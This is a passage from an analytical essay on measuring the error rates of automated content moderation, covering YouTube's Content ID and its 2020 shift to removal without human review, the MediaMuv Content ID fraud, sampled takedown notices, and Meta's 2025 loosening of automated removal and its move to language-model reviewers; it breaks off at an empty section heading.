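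Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and failed to flag 45% of those it should have caught. The abstract doesn't formally define the two rates, but this is the natural reading, since the system would have been wrong 90% of the time if both were shares of all uploads.

These results are only slightly better than those of a program that flags half of all videos at random. The system flagged 55% of the videos that deserved a flag and 45% of those that didn't. Yet the researchers call the technology advanced and blame the institutional arrangements around it, mainly YouTube's policies on who may use Content ID. They attribute the wrongful flags to "copyright trolls", people who make claims they have no right to make. They also found that the system worked better for the major record labels than for independent ones.

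An excellent matching program can produce such results if its reference library is bad. Suppose the library contains 55% of the protected recordings in the test, because many small labels have no access, and 45% of the free ones, because somebody has falsely registered them. A program that never made a matching error would then get exactly the same score as Content ID.

In that case, adjusting the match threshold would achieve little. A stricter threshold would still flag a perfect copy of a falsely registered song, and a looser one would still miss a song that nobody had registered. YouTube could reduce both wrongful flags and misses, without the usual trade-off between them, by admitting more genuine owners and checking everyone's claims more carefully.

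### How 45% fits with so few successful disputes

Uploaders successfully disputed about 0.35% of Content ID claims in 2025. This is compatible with the upload study's 45%, which is a share of the test videos that deserved no flag. The 0.35% is a share of all claims, most of which may well be correct.

Suppose a million uploads contain recorded music, and 1% of them use recordings that are free for anyone to use. If Content ID flags 55% of the 990,000 protected uploads and 45% of the 10,000 free ones, it makes 544,500 correct claims and 4,500 wrongful ones, so only 0.8% of its claims are wrongful. If about two in five of the wronged uploaders dispute the claim and win, successful disputes come to roughly 0.33% of claims, close to YouTube's figure.

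If 10% of uploads use free recordings, 8.3% of claims are wrongful. That rate would produce the same dispute record if about one wronged uploader in 24 objected and won. So we can't use the upload study to determine how many of YouTube's claims are mistaken unless we also know what share of real uploads resemble its test videos.

That share is probably small. A holiday video without music is an acceptable upload too, and Content ID will hardly ever flag it, because nothing in the library matches. The false positive rate across all of YouTube must therefore be far below 45%. To study wrongful flags, researchers need videos that could plausibly match something, and any such sample will have a higher false positive rate than ordinary traffic.

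The rate also depends on which recordings the researchers chose. The abstract doesn't list them, but well-known recordings whose copyright has expired would attract more false claims than obscure ones. If a few trolls with large catalogues made most of these claims, the rate could fall sharply once YouTube expelled them. The 45% figure is best read as the risk for one vulnerable class of material at one time. For somebody who works with that material, such as a music teacher, it is more relevant than a low average across the whole site.

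### A correct match is not a correct decision

Even when Content ID matches an upload correctly, the claim can be wrong, because its validity depends on several facts that no program can determine by comparing the files.

YouTube relies largely on claimants to tell it who owns a work, and their information may be false or incomplete. In *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020) points out that anyone with access to the matching tools can profit from uploads that match whatever they claim. He adds that YouTube appears to keep 40–50% of the advertising money from claimed videos. A wrongful claim on a video that previously had no advertisements therefore earns money for both YouTube and the claimant. This weakens YouTube's incentive to check claims.

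Whether a recording is still under copyright can depend on the country. A recording from 1960 is free to use in Germany but protected in the United States until 2067. A claimant who registers worldwide rights to it is therefore also claiming rights in countries where the copyright has expired. Bechtold and colleagues found that Content ID does not account for such regional differences.

Even the real owner of a valid copyright can't forbid every use, and a fingerprint leaves out the context that makes a quotation or parody lawful. *An Empirical Study of the Use of Automated Anti-Piracy Systems* (Jacques, Garstka and colleagues, 2018) describes a European Court of Justice ruling that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and express humour or mockery. A matching program may well detect that a video evokes an existing song, but it can't recognise humour or mockery.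 It is also more likely to flag a parody that stays close to the original tune.

Better fingerprinting would not help with any of these problems. Someone has to check the ownership records and the law, and watch the video to judge whether an exception applies. An AI evaluator that can read context may be better at recognising a quotation or a parody, but it will still be wrong if its operators give it a false record to check against.

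### The MediaMuv fraud

Two men in Arizona, Webster Batista Fernandez and Jose Teran, made a lot of money from false ownership records. Their company, MediaMuv, had no direct access to Content ID, so in April 2017 it signed a contract with an intermediary that did. MediaMuv described itself as the "writer, author, publisher, copyright holder and creator" of a huge music library, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men for Running a $20 Million YouTube Content ID* (2021). The men backed up their claims with forged documents.

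The people behind MediaMuv looked for Latin music that nobody was yet earning money from on YouTube and claimed it as their own. *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023) reports that they falsely claimed more than 50,000 songs and received about $23.4 million. That is an average of less than $500 a song over almost four years, so most artists had little reason to investigate, even if they noticed.

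The choice of songs also made disputes unlikely. An artist who had never registered a song would not miss the income from it. A fan who had uploaded the song without permission knew that the rightful owner could claim the video, but had no way of knowing that the money was going to someone else. Content ID correctly flagged these videos. Its only error was in who got paid, and the matching software could not have detected it.

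Phoenix New Times' *Federal Indictment Alleges “YouTube Thieves” Scammed Music Artists* describes a Twitter account that began warning about MediaMuv in January 2018 and posted 342 times over nearly four years, passing on complaints from YouTube creators. A grand jury indicted Teran and Batista in November 2021. Both pleaded guilty, and a federal court sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison and Batista to 46.

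After the sentencing, the authorities invited victims to come forward, and about 800 artists did. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* reports an agreed total of about $3.4 million. Even after a criminal conviction and a public appeal, victims' claims accounted for only about a seventh of the money the men had received.

The MediaMuv fraud shows that a claimant can make a living from wrongful flags, and that such a claimant will pick targets who are unlikely to object. Targets may therefore dispute fraudulent flags of this kind even less often than honest mistakes. MediaMuv was unusually large, though, and one case can't show how many smaller frauds exist.

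### Sampling takedown notices

By 2013, large rights holders were paying agents whose programs searched the web for infringing copies and sent Google millions of requests to remove links to them. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield took six months of these requests from Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. They drew 1,826 at random from the 108 million requests and, with a team of law students, compared each targeted page with the work it supposedly infringed.

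They found that 28.4% of the requests were questionable for at least one reason:

- 4.2% targeted material that plainly wasn't the work in question.
- 10.6% made it hard to tell which material the sender wanted removed, often because the link led to a page of search results.
- 4.6% failed to identify the copyrighted work.
- 7.3% concerned a possible fair use, such as a remix, a cover version or a mashup.
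- 2.3% involved a complaint about something other than copyright, such as a trademark.

Many of the plain mismatches seem to have come from crude keyword searches. The British record industry's trade association asked Google to remove a link to the film *The House of Usher* on behalf of the singer Usher. An agent for the television company HBO, looking for copies of the series *Girls*, targeted an episode of *New Girl*. Even with such crude software, possible fair uses outnumbered plain mismatches.

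Applied to all 108 million requests, 4.2% comes to about 4.5 million mismatches. The study gives a range of 2 million to 7 million, but that range uses the margin of error for a share near 50%. The margin for a share of 4.2% is smaller, which narrows the range to about 3.5 million to 5.5 million.

The 28.4% is a less certain measure of error. Urban and colleagues stress that a questionable request isn't necessarily invalid, and that they couldn't do a full fair-use analysis. A vague request may still point to a pirated film. But in 26% of cases the reviewers couldn't properly inspect the targeted material, usually because it was gone, and they assumed those requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. If plain mismatches were as common among those requests as among the rest, their overall share would be about 5.7% rather than 4.2%.

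The sample is also narrow. Google Web Search received 99.8% of the requests, and the archive contained none sent to YouTube. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected to news reports that almost 30% of all piracy takedown requests were problematic, because the study covered mostly requests to Google. The objection to the headlines is fair, but the study itself warns against extending its results to all takedown notices. Google helped pay for the research, though the researchers state that the company had no say in the methods or results.

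The 28.4% isn't comparable with the upload study's 45% either, because it is a share of removal requests, not of lawful pages.

People made mistakes at least as often as programs did. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70.2% were questionable. One woman in a dispute over modelling photographs sent more than half of the requests, but 36.8% of the rest were still questionable. Karaganis told TorrentFreak (*28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*) that human senders were worse on average, and that the problem with automation was that it made meaningful human review difficult or impossible.

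Google caught few of the errors. The same article reports that Google acted on 97.5% of requests. If that rate applied to the sample, Google refused at most 2.5% of the sampled requests. Even if every refused request was a plain mismatch, Google would still have acted on mismatches in another 1.7% of requests, or about 1.8 million.

Nobody in either sample had used the legal procedure for contesting a removal. The law doesn't require a search engine to tell a page's owner that it has removed the link, so many owners presumably never knew. An analyst who had only the dispute record would have counted no errors, even though at least one in 25 requests was plainly wrong.

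## Before and after: the 2020 switch to automated removal

A sudden change in appeal counts can show that a filter has got worse, although the counts can't show how often it is wrong. In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic led several large services to send home the people who reviewed flagged posts. YouTube then let its software remove many videos that a person would normally have checked first. Over the next three months, YouTube removed nearly twice as many videos as in the previous three, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

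### What YouTube changed

In normal times, according to YouTube's guide to its enforcement figures, software scans each video when the uploader tries to publish it and generally sends anything suspicious to a trained reviewer, who decides whether to remove it. The main exceptions are spam and new copies of videos that reviewers have already rejected, which the software removes by itself. Reviewers often overrule the software, and they clear millions of automatically flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*.

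On 16 March 2020, YouTube announced that its automated systems would start removing some videos without human review, which made an automated flag a veto in those cases. It warned that some of the removed videos might not break any rules.

Software was already the first to flag about 90% of the videos YouTube removed in the last quarter of 2019, according to Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*. The share was 95% in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. Both figures measure only how videos were found, so Android Central was wrong to take the 90% to mean removals without any human involvement. The pandemic mainly affected the next step, deciding what to do about a flagged video.

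YouTube described its decision as a choice between under-enforcement and over-enforcement. It could have limited the software to flagging what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos on the site. Instead it chose to "cast a wider net", knowing that many videos would get no human review and that it would remove some harmless ones.

YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in these areas more than tripled. According to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, extremism removals rose from about 260,000 videos in the first quarter to 921,000 in the second. The child-safety removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently but that might have endangered children.

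In terms of the threshold rule, YouTube judged that missing a harmful video was much worse than removing a harmless one, so it removed videos at a lower level of suspicion. Anthropic has since made a similar choice by using a deliberately broad classifier for biology questions.

### Removal without a strike

During the pandemic, YouTube also stopped giving strikes for videos it removed without human review, unless it had very high confidence that the video broke the rules. Normally, a channel gets a warning for its first violation and a strike for the next. The first strike stops the channel from posting for a week, the second stops it for two weeks, and a third can get the channel closed.

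This made each wrongful removal less harmful, because the uploader lost a video but could still use the channel. If wrongful removals did less harm, that was also a reason to set a lower threshold for removal, so the two policies were consistent.

YouTube closed roughly 2 million channels in each of the two quarters, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020). Closures would probably have risen if the additional removals had carried the usual strikes. The similar totals are only weak evidence that YouTube withheld those strikes, however, because spam accounted for 89% of closures in late 2019, and YouTube can close a channel devoted to spam without waiting for three strikes.

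The policy may also have discouraged appeals, since an uploader with no strike to clear has less reason to contest a removal, particularly if the video was old or unimportant. Some uploaders whose videos were wrongly removed in May may not have appealed, even though they would have in February.

### The figures for the two quarters

Tubefilter took these totals from YouTube's enforcement report, and the percentages follow from them:

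| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals, as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube wrote in its post that removals had "more than" doubled, but 11.4 million is only 1.9 times 6.1 million. TheWrap gives 5.6 million for the first quarter, which would make the statement true. But the marketing research firm WARC, which used the enforcement report when the first-quarter data came out, also gives 6.1 million, so that figure is probably right.

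These totals cover only videos that YouTube removed individually. When YouTube closes a channel, it also removes all of the channel's videos, and WARC puts the number removed this way at another 51.5 million in the first quarter.

Between the two quarters in the table, appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000. If the first 166,000 appeals in the second quarter succeeded about as often as those in the first, then about 75% of the additional appeals succeeded, a result YouTube did not mention. The 50% average would then combine ordinary appeals, most of which failed, with additional ones, most of which succeeded.

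A successful appeal of one of these removals is better evidence of a mistake than a successful Content ID dispute, which an uploader can win because the claimant didn't reply. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision looks at each appealed video. For many of the videos that software removed in 2020, this was the first time a person had looked at them.

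### How many of the additional removals were wrong

The appeal figures give a rough minimum for wrongful removals. YouTube removed 5.3 million more videos in the second quarter than in the first and reinstated 120,000 more on appeal. If removals and mistakes would otherwise have stayed at first-quarter levels, at least 120,000 of the additional 5.3 million removals, or about 2.3%, were wrongful.

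This floor is approximate. Uploaders have 30 days to appeal, and Google counts a reinstatement in the quarter when it happens, even if YouTube removed the video in the previous quarter. The second-quarter count therefore includes some videos removed in March and leaves out some that were removed in June and reinstated later. Reviewers may also have mistakenly restored some videos that broke the rules.

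We can estimate an upper bound by assuming that uploaders who did not appeal had as strong a case as those who did. Half of the 11.4 million removals, or 5.7 million, would then be wrongful, which is more than the entire increase in removals. Applying the 75% success rate to only the additional removals gives 4 million wrongful removals.

Selection bias makes both numbers implausibly high. YouTube removed 3.2 million videos as spam in that quarter, according to Axios, and it is hard to believe that half of them were legitimate.

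The true figure depends on how many wronged uploaders appealed and won. If that share was the same in both quarters, the results would be:

| Wronged uploaders who appealed and won | Additional wrongful removals | Share of the 5.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| All | 120,000 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 4 | 480,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.2 million | 23% |
| 1 in 20 | 2.4 million | 45% |

YouTube's figures are consistent with every row. They are also consistent with a change in the share between quarters, which the no-strike policy makes quite likely. If the share fell from one in ten to one in twenty, wrongful removals rose from 410,000 to 3.2 million. That increase of 2.8 million is more than twice the increase if the share stayed at one in ten.

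YouTube has said that its reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, which hints at the possible scale of wrongful removals without relying on appeals. If YouTube had removed everything its software flagged, those millions would have been wrongful removals. It presumably did not go that far, since it could still send doubtful cases to the remaining reviewers and let the software act alone only on higher scores. But enough of the flagged videos were harmless that the number of mistakes could have run into the millions.

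Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, discussed the mistakes with the Financial Times that September. *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation* (Low, 2020) reproduces the article, which states, in the newspaper's paraphrase, that the removals included "a significant proportion that broke no rules". In his quoted words, Mohan conceded only that the policy might have led to a "slightly higher number of videos coming down".

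YouTube could have estimated its rate of wrongful removals by asking reviewers to re-examine a random sample of the removed videos. Reviewers already check a sample of the videos that people have watched, and YouTube publishes the estimated share of views that went to videos it should have removed. It publishes no similar estimate for wrongful removals. The published estimate is also unreliable for the last two weeks of March and the first two of April 2020, because YouTube had too few people to check the sample.

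### Other changes in the same months

Comparing two quarters can mislead if something other than the filter changed, and much else changed in the spring of 2020. Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation*, published early in the pandemic, mentions that user traffic was at record levels. People stuck at home probably uploaded more videos, which would have increased removals even if the filter had stayed the same.

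However, higher volume should not make appeals more successful. If YouTube had received twice as many uploads and judged them as carefully as before, removals, appeals and reinstatements would all have roughly doubled, and the success rate would have stayed at about 25%. Instead, reinstatements almost quadrupled. The higher success rate is therefore better evidence of a fall in accuracy than the rise in removals is, because removals could have risen for several reasons.

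YouTube also had new rules to enforce. In March it was already removing videos that discouraged people from seeking medical treatment, and on 20 May it added a page on COVID-19 misinformation to its guidelines, according to its log of pandemic changes (YouTube, 2021). These rules made more videos subject to removal, and people may also apply new rules less consistently than old ones. We can't tell how many removals the new rules caused, because until 2022 YouTube counted misinformation in the same category as spam and scams. But they can't explain why removals for extremism more than tripled.

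Appeals may have become easier to win within the quarter. YouTube had warned in March that appeals would take longer, but it later assigned extra staff to review them quickly. If a backlog from late March carried over into April, the first-quarter success rate would be too low and the second-quarter rate too high. The effect was probably small, since the rate in the last quarter of 2019 was about 22%, close to the first-quarter figure. That comparison is rough, because YouTube revised its 2019 reinstatement figures in June 2020 and stopped counting appeals against lesser penalties, such as age restrictions.

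Reviewers may also have behaved differently. Before the switch, granting an appeal usually meant overruling another person, whereas afterwards it often meant overruling a machine. If reviewers are more willing to overrule a machine, the success rate of appeals would rise somewhat even with no loss of accuracy. YouTube's figures don't separate this effect from a real rise in mistakes, but the effect seems unlikely to account for a doubling.

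The estimates also depend on the baseline. WARC describes the 6.1 million removals in the first quarter of 2020 as about 2 million below normal, and Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* gives just under 9 million for the second quarter of 2019. Removals in the second quarter of 2020 were only 27%, or 2.4 million, higher than a year earlier. If the 120,000 additional reinstatements all came from this smaller increase, the floor would rise from 2.3% to 5%.

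### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook, which also owned Instagram, sent its reviewers home in the same month, but the results were mixed. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* lists the number of posts the company acted against:

| Service and type of material | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
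| Facebook: terrorism | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |
| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million |
| Facebook: suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Instagram: child nudity and exploitation | about 1 million | 479,000 |

Tubefilter contrasts YouTube, which erred towards removing too much, with Facebook, which apparently erred towards removing too little. The contrast fits suicide and self-injury content but not hate speech, where Facebook's removals grew by a larger factor than YouTube's total removals.

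Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, explained the declines to reporters in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020). Reviewers could not look at very graphic material at home with other people around. The software also applies a reviewer's decision on one post to many identical or similar posts, so when reviewers made fewer decisions in a category, the software had fewer to apply.

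The rise in hate-speech removals had a different cause. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) attributes it to better detection in English and the expansion of automated tools in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. Some of these improvements dated from the first quarter. When a French journalist asked whether there had been more hate speech during lockdown, Rosen again attributed the rise in removals to automation. Outsiders could not check this because Facebook did not yet publish an estimate of how much hate speech people saw.

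Later figures support both explanations. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that Instagram's removals for suicide and self-injury rose back to 1.3 million in the third quarter, as more reviewers returned. Hate-speech removals on Facebook stayed at 22.1 million. However, part of the earlier fall was a classification error. *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), a log kept by Facebook's parent company, Meta, records that some self-injury posts had been counted as violent and graphic content.

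When a platform loses reviewers, which kind of mistake becomes more common depends on what happens to flagged items that nobody is available to check. YouTube removed many of these videos, and its wrongful removals rose. Where Facebook relied on people to decide, removals fell, and it probably missed more harmful posts. Developers who plan for people to review an AI evaluator's vetoes face the same question, because at some point there will be more vetoes than the reviewers can handle.

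Facebook's appeal record for these months is nearly useless as a measure of mistakes. The company had few people to review appeals, so it often let users state only that they disagreed with a removal. Staff looked at these responses in aggregate to find problems, but Meta did not count them as appeals until 2022, so recorded appeals dropped to near zero in every category.

Yet Facebook was clearly making mistakes. In the second quarter it restored, without an appeal, 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorism and 135,000 it had removed as organised hate, about 6% and 3% of the quarter's removals in those categories. The terrorism posts alone outnumbered all the videos YouTube reinstated by more than three to one, although YouTube was accepting appeals and Facebook mostly wasn't. A company that looks for its own mistakes can evidently find many that an appeal process would miss, especially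 when it has applied one wrong decision to thousands of copies of the same content.

### The partial return of human reviewers

In September 2020, YouTube brought back more of its reviewers. Mohan told the Financial Times that software was good at identifying videos that might be harmful, but often not so good at deciding which to remove. He said trained people made more nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation.

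YouTube brought human reviewers back gradually, and not fully. If it had fully reversed the switch on a known date, a return to the old success rate would have been strong evidence that automation had caused the change. Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) asked how many reviewers were back but had no answer by publication. In April 2021, YouTube said it would continue to rely more on technology because infections were rising in some parts of the world. It had removed over 9.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2020, fewer than at the peak but still about 50% more than before the pandemic.

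Appeals have since become more common and less successful. In a later quarter, for which Google was displaying figures in March 2025, uploaders appealed 5.1% of 9.5 million removals and won 15% of those appeals. YouTube therefore reinstated about 0.8% of the videos it removed, close to the 0.7% of early 2020. The share of removals appealed had nearly doubled since then, so it would be unwise to assume that a fixed share of wronged uploaders will appeal.

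The software has also changed, and the 2020 figures describe classifiers that are now several generations old. PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* reports that in December 2025 Mohan, by then YouTube's chief executive, said the platform's AI moderation was improving "literally every week", while creators were complaining daily of wrongful channel closures. The 2020 figures are more useful as evidence of what happens when an operator removes a human check than as an estimate of how often current software is wrong.

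### Whether missed harm would have been worse

YouTube defended its policy on the grounds that missing harmful videos would have been worse than removing harmless ones. The bounds make it possible to test this. Let w be the share of the additional removals that were wrongful, and suppose that those videos would otherwise have stayed up. With cA again as the cost of a wrongful acceptance and cR as the cost of a wrongful rejection, the policy did more good than harm if

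cA / cR > w / (1 − w).

At the floor of 2.3%, the right-hand side is about 1/42, so the policy was worthwhile unless a wrongful removal was more than 42 times as harmful as a missed violation. At the implausible ceiling of 75%, it is 3, so a missed violation would have to be more than three times as harmful as a wrongful removal. Most people would probably accept that ratio for a video that recruits for a terrorist group or exploits a child, but they might not for a foolish dare or a few seconds of nudity. An average over 5.3 million videos hides these differences.

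Instagram's experience suggests that under-enforcement would have done real harm. It removed about a million fewer suicide and self-injury posts in the second quarter than in the first, and the rebound in removals in the third suggests that people had not stopped posting them. Anti-racism campaigners in France reported that hate speech had risen by more than 40% on Twitter, which had also switched to automation, and found that Twitter removed less than 12% of it. These figures come from *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content* (Scott and Kayali, 2020).

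Mohan also pointed to the speed of automated removal, saying that over half of the videos had come down before anyone watched them and over 80% before they had ten views. Axios gives a lower figure of 42% for videos with no views. Early removal prevents harm only if the video was harmful, and otherwise it deprives the uploader of the whole audience.

YouTube had another option besides these two. In its March announcement, it had said that some unreviewed videos might not appear in search results, on the homepage or in recommendations. Anyone with the link can still watch a video restricted this way while it waits for a reviewer, so a mistake harms the uploader less than a removal would. But people can also keep sharing links to harmful videos, so the restriction is reasonable for doubtful cases but not for the worst content.

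Wrongful removals can also be very harmful when filters target extremism, which makes the case for over-enforcement there less clear. Activists in Syria use social media to document possible war crimes, and their footage may look much like the propaganda the filters are meant to catch. Scott and Kayali report that platforms closed scores of these activists' accounts overnight after the switch, often with no right to appeal.

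## Before and after: Meta's 2025 cut in automated removal

In January 2025, five years after YouTube expanded its automated removal, Meta cut back its own on Facebook and Instagram because it estimated that it was taking down too many harmless posts. It reported that by the end of March, mistakes in the United States had fallen by half and the amount of harmful content people saw had changed little. Both results come from Meta's own measurements, and Meta was loosening its rules at the same time.

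### What Meta changed

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of pieces of content every day. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one to two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks, which implies a precision of 80–90%. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, blamed scanning for every kind of violation, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025).

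Meta kept scanning for illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, it began to rely more on user reports before acting. It also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more signals, raised the thresholds for automated removal and sometimes required several layers of review.

Unlike higher thresholds, better signals can reduce wrongful removals without letting more violations through. Meta made all these changes within a few months, so its results can't show how much each one contributed.

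Meta also loosened its rules, which makes the comparison even harder. It rewrote its hate-speech policy to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Leaving such a post up doesn't correct a mistake, because removing it was correct under the old rules. Meta doesn't count the post as missed harm either, because the new rules allow it.

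### How Meta counts its mistakes

Meta published its first global precision figures in December 2025. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the figures come from reviewers who re-examine samples of removed content and label whether each item broke the rules. Two people may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Unlike appeal records, these samples can include removals that nobody appealed.

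Meta still decides what counts as a mistake, because its labellers apply Meta's rules, not the law. If a labeller misunderstands a dialect or a joke the same way the original reviewer did, the labeller will confirm the error.

Meta also estimates its total number of wrongful removals, which it calls false positive volume. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company measures precision for each type of violation, multiplies the error share by the number of removals of that type, and adds up the results. Measuring each type separately matters because most removals are spam. Suppose Facebook removes 300 million pieces of spam, 5% of them wrongly, and 5 million posts for inciting violence, 40% of them wrongly. Its overall precision is 94.4%, and applying that figure to the incitement removals would give about 280,000 mistakes instead of 2 million.

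### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals

Engadget and EMARKETER collected these counts from Meta's enforcement reports:

| Removed | January–March 2024 | October–December 2024 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 7.4 million | – | 3.4 million |
| Bullying and harassment | 7.9 million | – | 5.1 million |
| Spam | 436 million | 730 million | 366 million |
| Fake accounts | 631 million | 1.4 billion | 1 billion |

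Removals of spam and fake accounts together fell by about a third from one quarter to the next, but were still higher than a year earlier. These totals rise and fall with spammers' activity, so they are poor evidence of a more lenient filter. The 54% drop in removals of hateful content and the 35% drop for bullying are better evidence, although the looser hate-speech rules account for some of the drop in hateful content removals.

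SMEX (2025), a digital-rights group in Beirut, objected that a filter that removes less will automatically make fewer mistakes. If Meta had halved both its removals and its mistakes, its precision would not have improved.

Suppose instead that Meta used to remove 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly, and then removed a third fewer and made half as many mistakes. It would now remove 67 posts, 7.5 of them wrongly, so the error share would fall from 15% to 11%. But about 25 of the 33 posts it no longer removed would be ones that broke the rules, so it would give up more than three correct removals for each mistake it avoided. The ratio would be nearly six to one if the original error share was 10%, and a little over two to one if it was 20%. These are only illustrations, because Meta reported the halving for the United States alone and did not explain how it calculated the figure.

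Meta's later *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claims a larger fall in mistakes in the United States, of more than 75% "on a weekly basis". Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a global precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was therefore still a mistake. That is the lower end of the estimate for December 2024, so precision may have improved a lot since then or hardly at all.

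Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter, or more than half a million a day combined. Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* also cites a claim by Meta that weekly mistakes worldwide had fallen by over 90% since January. If both figures covered the same mistakes, Meta would have been making more than 5 million a day before the change. That would mean over 25 million removals a day if 20% of them were mistakes, and such a total is hard to reconcile with Meta's description of "millions". The 90% figure probably covers a narrower set of mistakes, perhaps excluding spam.

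Meta also said that users had produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in the quarter. Services seldom publish this total, which is needed to calculate the share of content wrongly removed. If it was at least 200 billion, Meta wrongly removed no more than about 0.03% of content. This is close to the false positive rate, because nearly all content is acceptable. Even with a rate this low, one removal in ten can be wrong because violations are rare.

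The figures were stable in the last quarter of 2025, with one exception. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug raised false positives by over 100% during "a very brief period". A quarterly average can hide a serious failure. If the period was a week, people who posted then would have faced twice the usual risk of wrongful removal, but the quarter's total of false positives would have risen by only about 8%.

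### Mistaken account bans

Both of Meta's measures count pieces of content, so they can't be used to confirm or refute complaints that people wrongly lost whole accounts in 2025. Facebook removed a billion accounts as fake in the first quarter. If one in a thousand of those was genuine, a million people or organisations lost an account by mistake.

In its third-quarter report, Meta promised to keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure it wasn't enforcing policies that no longer existed. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, also agreed to examine for the first time how the company disables accounts. Neither step provides an error rate, but both suggest that some bans needed review.

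Constantin's *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) reported that Facebook and Instagram were still deleting accounts by mistake in 2026, and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. Four months earlier, Meta had promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people would make the final decision on such appeals, but that doesn't help users who can't get past the automated stages.

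Even a short ban can do lasting damage. Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on 17 October 2026, at the height of a national day of action. According to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, the company first blamed unusually high rates of posting and then, a day later, a security system that had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. In Brazil, where President Lula's campaign had complained of restrictions before an election, Meta told a court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. A deadline like this limits the damage from a wrongful veto without requiring a more accurate filter.

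### Language models take over review

Meta had been testing large language models as moderators since early 2025. In one early use, the reverse of a veto, the models cleared posts from the review queue when they were highly confident that nothing was wrong, which left human reviewers more time for doubtful cases. According to a Financial Times report that Wallace cites, the models had replaced people for about half of all review requests by June 2026. Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year.

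Meta says that in its tests the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. The reduction in errors is modest, with the models making 87 for every 100 the reviewers make. But the models did better on both measures, so if the tests are sound, the models are better at telling which posts break the rules. Meta reports larger gains in some categories. For sexual solicitation, it says the models caught more than twice as many violations and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

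The published figures are consistent with a small improvement. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June. Facebook's figure has hardly changed since the previous autumn, while Instagram's rose from over 87%. On Facebook, views of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of all views to 0.07–0.08% over the same half-year, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement.

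*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises Guardian interviews in which Meta employees said that the models miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often take down posts they shouldn't. These complaints are consistent with a precision of 91%, because that still allows millions of mistakes and a global average can hide poor results in less common languages.

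The way Meta trains and tests the models may also hide some errors. The models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, and Meta checks them against its most experienced reviewers. The check should expose careless mistakes, but not misreadings that the experienced reviewers share. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure how much violating content people see. If the measuring model and the enforcing model miss the same posts, the figures will be too low. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals but urged Meta to publish its test results.

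### How much more harmful content people saw

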